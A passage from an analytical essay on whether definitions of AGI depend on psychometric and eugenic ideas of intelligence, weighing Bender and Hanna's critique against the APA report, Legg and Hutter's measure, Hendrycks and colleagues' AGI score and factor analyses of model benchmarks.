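Their suspicion of the statement is still reasonable. It appeared as a defence of a book whose authors thought it highly likely that genes contributed to the racial gap, and Campbell complained that the arrangement of its points nudged readers towards a genetic explanation.

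### The American Psychological Association's report

The APA responded to the same dispute by appointing a task force of eleven, which spent much longer on the question. All eleven endorsed the task force's 1996 report, *Intelligence*, by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues. Three members, Thomas Bouchard, John Loehlin and Robert Perloff, had also signed Gottfredson's statement.

| Question | Gottfredson and the signatories | Neisser and colleagues |
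|---|---|---|
| How heritable are differences between individuals? | 0.4 to 0.8 | About 0.45 in children and 0.75 in adults |
| How large is the average gap between black and white Americans? | About 15 points | About 15 points, perhaps shrinking |
| Do the tests underpredict black Americans' later performance? | No | No |
| What causes the gap? | No definitive answer; genes could be involved | Unknown; no direct support for a genetic explanation |
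| Do the tests cover all of intelligence? | They all measure the same intelligence | No; they miss practical sense and creativity, for example |

Gottfredson later wrote that the task force's conclusions reinforced her own. That is fair on individual differences and on the tests' power to predict. But the task force admitted that there was little direct evidence on the causes of the racial gap, and the evidence it had did not favour the genetic hypothesis. It cited a German study of children whose fathers were American soldiers, which found no difference in average score between those with black fathers and those with white fathers. It also cited studies that used blood groups to estimate black Americans' African ancestry and found no significant correlation with IQ.

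They were also more hopeful than Gottfredson's signatories about the IQ gap closing. In mathematics, the difference between black and white 17-year-olds had fallen from about 1.1 standard deviations in 1978 to 0.65 in 1990. They treated this only as a reason to think that the IQ gap might be narrowing too, because school achievement is not the same as IQ. Nisbett (2012), updating the report for the same journal, judged that it was still "in many ways a good summary" of the field.

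The two documents define intelligence in much the same way. The task force opened by observing that people differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt to their environment, learn from experience and reason. Bubeck and his colleagues could have cited that passage instead with almost no change to their definition.

### Was there another source to cite?

Bender and Hanna draw a much stronger conclusion from the removal. They write that Bubeck and his colleagues "had no other source to cite for a definition of intelligence", because discussions of intelligence in people or machines are "race science all the way down".

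Taken literally, this is false. Sixteen years earlier, Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Hutter had gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Eighteen of the definitions come from AI researchers, and none of those mentions IQ, heredity or human groups. John McCarthy, for instance, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter's own definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", draws on features they found throughout the list.

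Some of the psychologists in the collection also reject the idea of a single ranking. Howard Gardner defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or make products that a culture values, and believed there were several. Robert Sternberg, who according to Campbell refused to sign the 1994 statement, defined intelligence as skill in achieving what one wants in life within one's own society.

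But Gottfredson's definition is in the collection too. Legg and Hutter list it between two dictionary entries, as a "common statement with 52 expert signatories", and mention *The Bell Curve* only as the source of another definition, Herrnstein and Murray's "cognitive ability". They also include one from Arthur Jensen, the psychologist best known for arguing that the racial gap is partly genetic. An AI researcher could have copied Gottfredson's sentence from this list without learning about the dispute that produced it, though nobody has shown that Bubeck did. The collection also supports a milder version of Bender and Hanna's complaint, that AI researchers have reused definitions from psychology without asking what their authors were defending.

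Another possibility is that the paper did not need the definition. Bender and Hanna mention no other changes to the paper, and they describe its authors as still claiming to see sparks of AGI in GPT-4. If the authors could delete the 1994 definition and keep their conclusion, the conclusion did not depend on it. In that case, they did not build their argument on Gottfredson's work, but the definition probably did little to guide their choice of tests either. Bender's first objection on the livestream was that the paper lacked construct validity, meaning that its authors had not shown that their tests measured intelligence in a language model. That objection applies whatever source they cite.

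The authors may simply have been careless. They described all 52 signatories as psychologists, although Garrett Hardin was an ecologist and Vincent Sarich an anthropologist. (Bender and Hanna repeat the mistake.) They also missed or ignored the mention of *The Bell Curve* in the statement's opening sentence. Bubeck used the definition again in his talk, so it was probably not a stray reference added by a coauthor. ZenosTortoise hinted that he might have chosen it deliberately to reveal his own views. Nothing else known about the episode supports this, and the quick removal counts slightly against it, though embarrassment could also explain the speed.

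Hanna suggested a more ordinary explanation on the same livestream. She said computer scientists borrow whatever is convenient from neighbouring fields, and intelligence attracts them because it looks measurable and has a body of research behind it. They need not believe the theory behind what they borrow. This explains both the careless citation and why the authors gave it up so easily, and it fits the known facts better than the later claim by Hanna and Bender that the authors had nothing else to cite.

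## Whether the concept of AGI depends on the psychologists' concept of intelligence

Bender and Hanna think that a different citation would not have fixed the problem with the Microsoft paper, because they object to measuring intelligence at all. In a podcast episode recorded in December 2025, they discussed a newer definition of AGI that also draws on psychology. Hanna said that "the rank ordering, the quantification" made it a eugenicist project, whoever the psychologists were. Bender added that a source with no link to eugenics would still belong to "the same project".

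In the encyclopedia article, Bender extends the charge to the whole field of AI. Definitions of artificial intelligence tend to rely on human intelligence, which Bender calls an ill-defined concept "based on race science" and on the belief that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities.

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, places this complaint in a longer history. Aristotle argued that people who possess reason should rule, and that someone who lacks it is a slave by nature. Christian Europe valued piety above cleverness for centuries, but colonial powers revived the argument to justify taking land from peoples they judged mentally inferior. Cave thinks some of this survives in AI. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that for most of the last two thousand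 years people would have thought this plainly false, and that even Galton believed achievement also took zeal and hard work.

Rua Williams, who teaches computing at Purdue University, adds the experience of disabled people in the book *Disabling Intelligences* (2025). According to Quinn's (2026) review of the same title, the book's central comparison is between eugenics, which divided lives into worthy and unworthy, and AI, which Williams argues is now producing "a separation between worthy and unworthy minds".

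### When origins matter

Judging an idea true or false by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. For example, Galton and Pearson, who invented the correlation coefficient, were both eugenicists, but the coefficient's value for a given set of data doesn't depend on what they believed. Van der Maas and colleagues later used it to show that g might not exist.

Cave avoids the fallacy, saying that the history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". Hanna and Bender mostly avoid it too, since they object mainly to what the measure does. But the opinions of particular psychologists don't support that objection, so Hanna and Bender need to show that ranking is itself eugenic. A decathlon ranks athletes by their total score across ten events, and people don't consider it eugenic. Intelligence tests became part of eugenics when people treated the scores as inborn worth and used them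 to decide who should have children. A critic could answer that intelligence has more prestige than running and jumping, so publicly ranking minds encourages people to look down on those near the bottom. That is plausible, but it is a claim about effects and needs its own evidence.

Origins sometimes matter. If people believe something only because an authority said so, learning that the authority was prejudiced removes their reason for believing it. An old assumption may also still affect the results of a current measure. Lung-function software in the United States long assumed that black patients naturally had 10 to 15% less lung capacity than white patients, an idea promoted in the 1850s by Samuel Cartwright, a physician who defended slavery. Removing the assumption changes which patients count as ill. Definitions of AGI can be tested in the same way, by removing what came from the psychologists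 and seeing what changes.

### Two meanings of "general"

Psychologists and AI researchers use the word "general" differently. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has.

If three programs scored 1, 2 and 3 out of 100 on every test in a large set, their scores would correlate perfectly and one factor would explain all the variance, yet none of the programs could do much. If three other programs scored 100 on every test, they would be as general as the tests could measure, but there would be no common factor because their scores wouldn't vary. The psychologists' g describes how scores vary across a population, while AGI in its usual sense describes what a single system can do. A machine could therefore be an AGI even if g turned out to be a statistical artifact.

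Some researchers do tie AGI to the psychologists' concept of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe AGI as reflecting the variance that artificial systems' performances share, in parallel with g in people. They also quote the definition from the 1994 statement, a year after the Microsoft paper did, though they find it unsatisfactory because it only lists examples of intelligence. Bender and Hanna's claim of dependence is true of Gignac and Szodorai's definition of AGI, which rests entirely on g, but that definition is unusual.

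### Definitions based on work and on rewards

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition rests on economic assumptions and uses no scale of minds or anything else from psychometrics. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that it treats other kinds of work as less valuable, which would include caring for one's own children. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set a cruder standard, $100 billion in profits. The history of IQ is not a good reason to object to either standard, though people have other good reasons to do so.

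Legg and Hutter's definition is a harder case, because it was meant to rank. In 2007 they turned their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is an agent, meaning anything that acts and receives rewards, and $\mu$ is an environment. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

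Suppose there are only two environments, a button game with a complexity of 2 bits and a maze with a complexity of 4 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16.

| | Reward in button game | Reward in maze | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5/4 + 1.0/16 = 0.1875 |

Agent A ranks higher, although B has the better plain average (0.75 against 0.5). The calculation puts both agents on one scale without using test scores, human beings or a theory of heredity. Someone can therefore reach the idea of ranking minds from mathematics as well as from Galton.

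The ranking is less objective than it looks, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If another language described the maze in 2 bits and the button game in 4, A would score 0.10 and B about 0.28, reversing the order. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that this problem affects the full measure, which sums over every computable environment. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* gives "universal intelligence", Legg and Hutter's name for their measure, as an example of a definition wrongly presented as value-free. One value built into the measure is that an agent scores well by achieving whatever goals it has, and gains nothing by asking whether they are worth achieving.

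### Ten abilities and one total

The definition that Hanna and Bender were discussing borrows openly from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of factor analysis. Carroll's version puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the base. The paper adapts ten broad abilities and makes each worth ten points.

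| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

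They scored only these two models, so the figures say nothing about later ones.

Hanna and Bender looked into the three psychologists the theory is named after. According to two critics whom Hanna quoted, Raymond Cattell combined eugenics with his own religion, Beyondism. John Carroll signed the 1994 statement. Hendrycks and colleagues also borrow Arthur Jensen's comparison of overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower. But the third psychologist, John Horn, denied that g existed, which counts against Bender's description of the theory as a way to rank people by "this one g factor". The AGI score doesn't use g either. It is an equally weighted sum of ten abilities, and it would be the same if those abilities were uncorrelated.

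Bender's objection about validity is stronger. Psychologists developed these tests for people, and a test that measures memory in a person may measure something else in a machine. Bender pointed out that a few lines of ordinary code can do one of the sample tasks, which is to add a number to a short list and then reverse it. In people, skill at such tasks correlates with other abilities, but we can't assume the same of software. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate the objection by treating success on particular datasets as necessary but not sufficient, and by asking evaluators to vary the questions. Someone would still have to show that the adapted tests predict how well a machine does on other tasks.

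Research on human intelligence also shaped the list of abilities. Factor analysis identifies the ways in which people differ, so it detects little of an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree, such as recognising a chair from behind. Yet a machine may lack exactly that kind of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues include some tasks of this kind, which are easy for people, under headings that come mostly from research on human differences.

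Speed is the clearest case of an inherited assumption. Bender asked listeners to imagine a system made of rocks and tides that could do everything an AGI should do, but on a geological timescale. The system would lose points for slowness, and Bender saw no reason for this except the habit of ranking people by how quickly they answer. Hanna called the criterion ableist. Speed matters in practice for a machine that has to drive a car or hold a conversation, but a buyer could check it separately. Dropping the speed category and rescaling the other nine leaves GPT-4 at 27% and raises GPT-5 to 60%, so the assumption has a small effect on the scores.

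The standard matters far more if someone applies it to people. Hawking, who in later life wrote by slowly selecting words on a screen, would have lost several of the speed points. A deaf adult could lose most of the points for auditory processing and two more for auditory working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the score only for machines, and say that 100% represents a highly proficient person. But their definition implies that many people fall short of general intelligence, which makes Williams's worry about worthy and unworthy minds concrete.

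Hanna also objected to the knowledge tests. A top mark in an American school examination earns the point for US history, and the other history categories are European, world and art history. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. They also acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total score could mislead, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

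### Does one factor explain AI scores?

Several groups have run factor analysis on the scores of AI models, treating each model like a person taking tests. A single factor usually explains more of the variance in these scores than in human test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% for 83 models on six kinds of creative task.

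Other analyses find structure beyond a single factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors are stronger than random data would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor, though two knowledge-heavy benchmarks overlap more than that factor explains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

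Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Krakauer also compared older and newer models on four benchmarks. The factor explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This might mean that models are starting to specialise, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that this sample is too small to establish it.

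A large first factor does not show that the models share a mental capacity. Suppose each model's score on five benchmarks depended only on its release date and some luck, with the date accounting for 90% of the variance on each. Every pair of benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.9, and the first component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 92%, of the total variance, even though the scores were correlated only because of release dates. Real models do improve with time, and Krakauer adds that they learn from overlapping collections of text and that companies aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the more general point that factor analysis cannot settle what causes g in machines, just as it could not in people.

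In these studies, a single number summarises models' scores on commonly used benchmarks rather well, which also counts against the view that ranking models is meaningless.

### General intelligence without a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep the idea of general intelligence without ranking systems by it. They define it much as Legg and Hutter do, by how many kinds of goal a system can achieve and in how many kinds of environment. But there are countless goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight them. If one formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible would give a very different result.

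GPT-5's overall score, for example, could be anywhere from zero, if only storing memories counted, to 100%, if only mathematics did. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy. So neither one silly mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

Their argument still allows some comparisons. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The factor studies don't refute their argument, because benchmarks cover only a small part of what a mind might do. But if their view is at least coherent, Hanna and Bender are wrong to treat general intelligence and ranking as the same idea.

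Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having, and they think people should make those choices openly instead of presenting them as technical. They agree with the critics that intelligence research has a racist and ableist history. But they warn that sceptics of AGI, among whom they list Gebru and Torres, risk treating its definitions as more alike than they are. The definitions above do differ in this way. OpenAI's is based on work, Legg and Hutter's is based on reward, and only some of the others depend on psychometrics.

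In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and a larger group nevertheless argue that AGI is a poor goal for research. They warn that the shared term hides disagreement about what to build, and that appeals to generality let developers put off deciding what a system is for. They recommend many specific goals instead. They grant that better definitions might solve these problems, but predict that "intelligence" and "generality" would go on attracting hype however carefully researchers defined them. This prediction about people's behaviour is reasonable given how companies have used the words, but it gives no reason to call the concept itself incoherent.

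A commentary in Nature in February 2026 took almost the opposite view. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that, by reasonable standards, AGI had already arrived. They informally defined AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argued that we judge other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their case and other philosophers' replies.

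This standard doesn't rank people, since every ordinary person meets it. It does assume that people have general intelligence, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran identified this assumption as the important step. The assumption is harmless if "general" means only that people can do many different things. The commentary would depend on g only if it claimed that one underlying capacity explains all these abilities. The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the behavioural standard itself, arguing that an enormous table of stored answers could give the right replies without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its replies.

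The Nature commentary disagrees most directly with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues about the role of physical skill in defining AGI. It treats requiring physical skill as a bias against machines, and notes that Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that the commentary itself defines AGI by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. For Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, leaving out physical tasks is a choice about which abilities to value. This choice affects which systems count as AGI. Some definitions include a test proposed by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. A system that works only through text could meet the commentary's standard and fail Wozniak's test, and no fact about IQ or its history would settle which standard to use.
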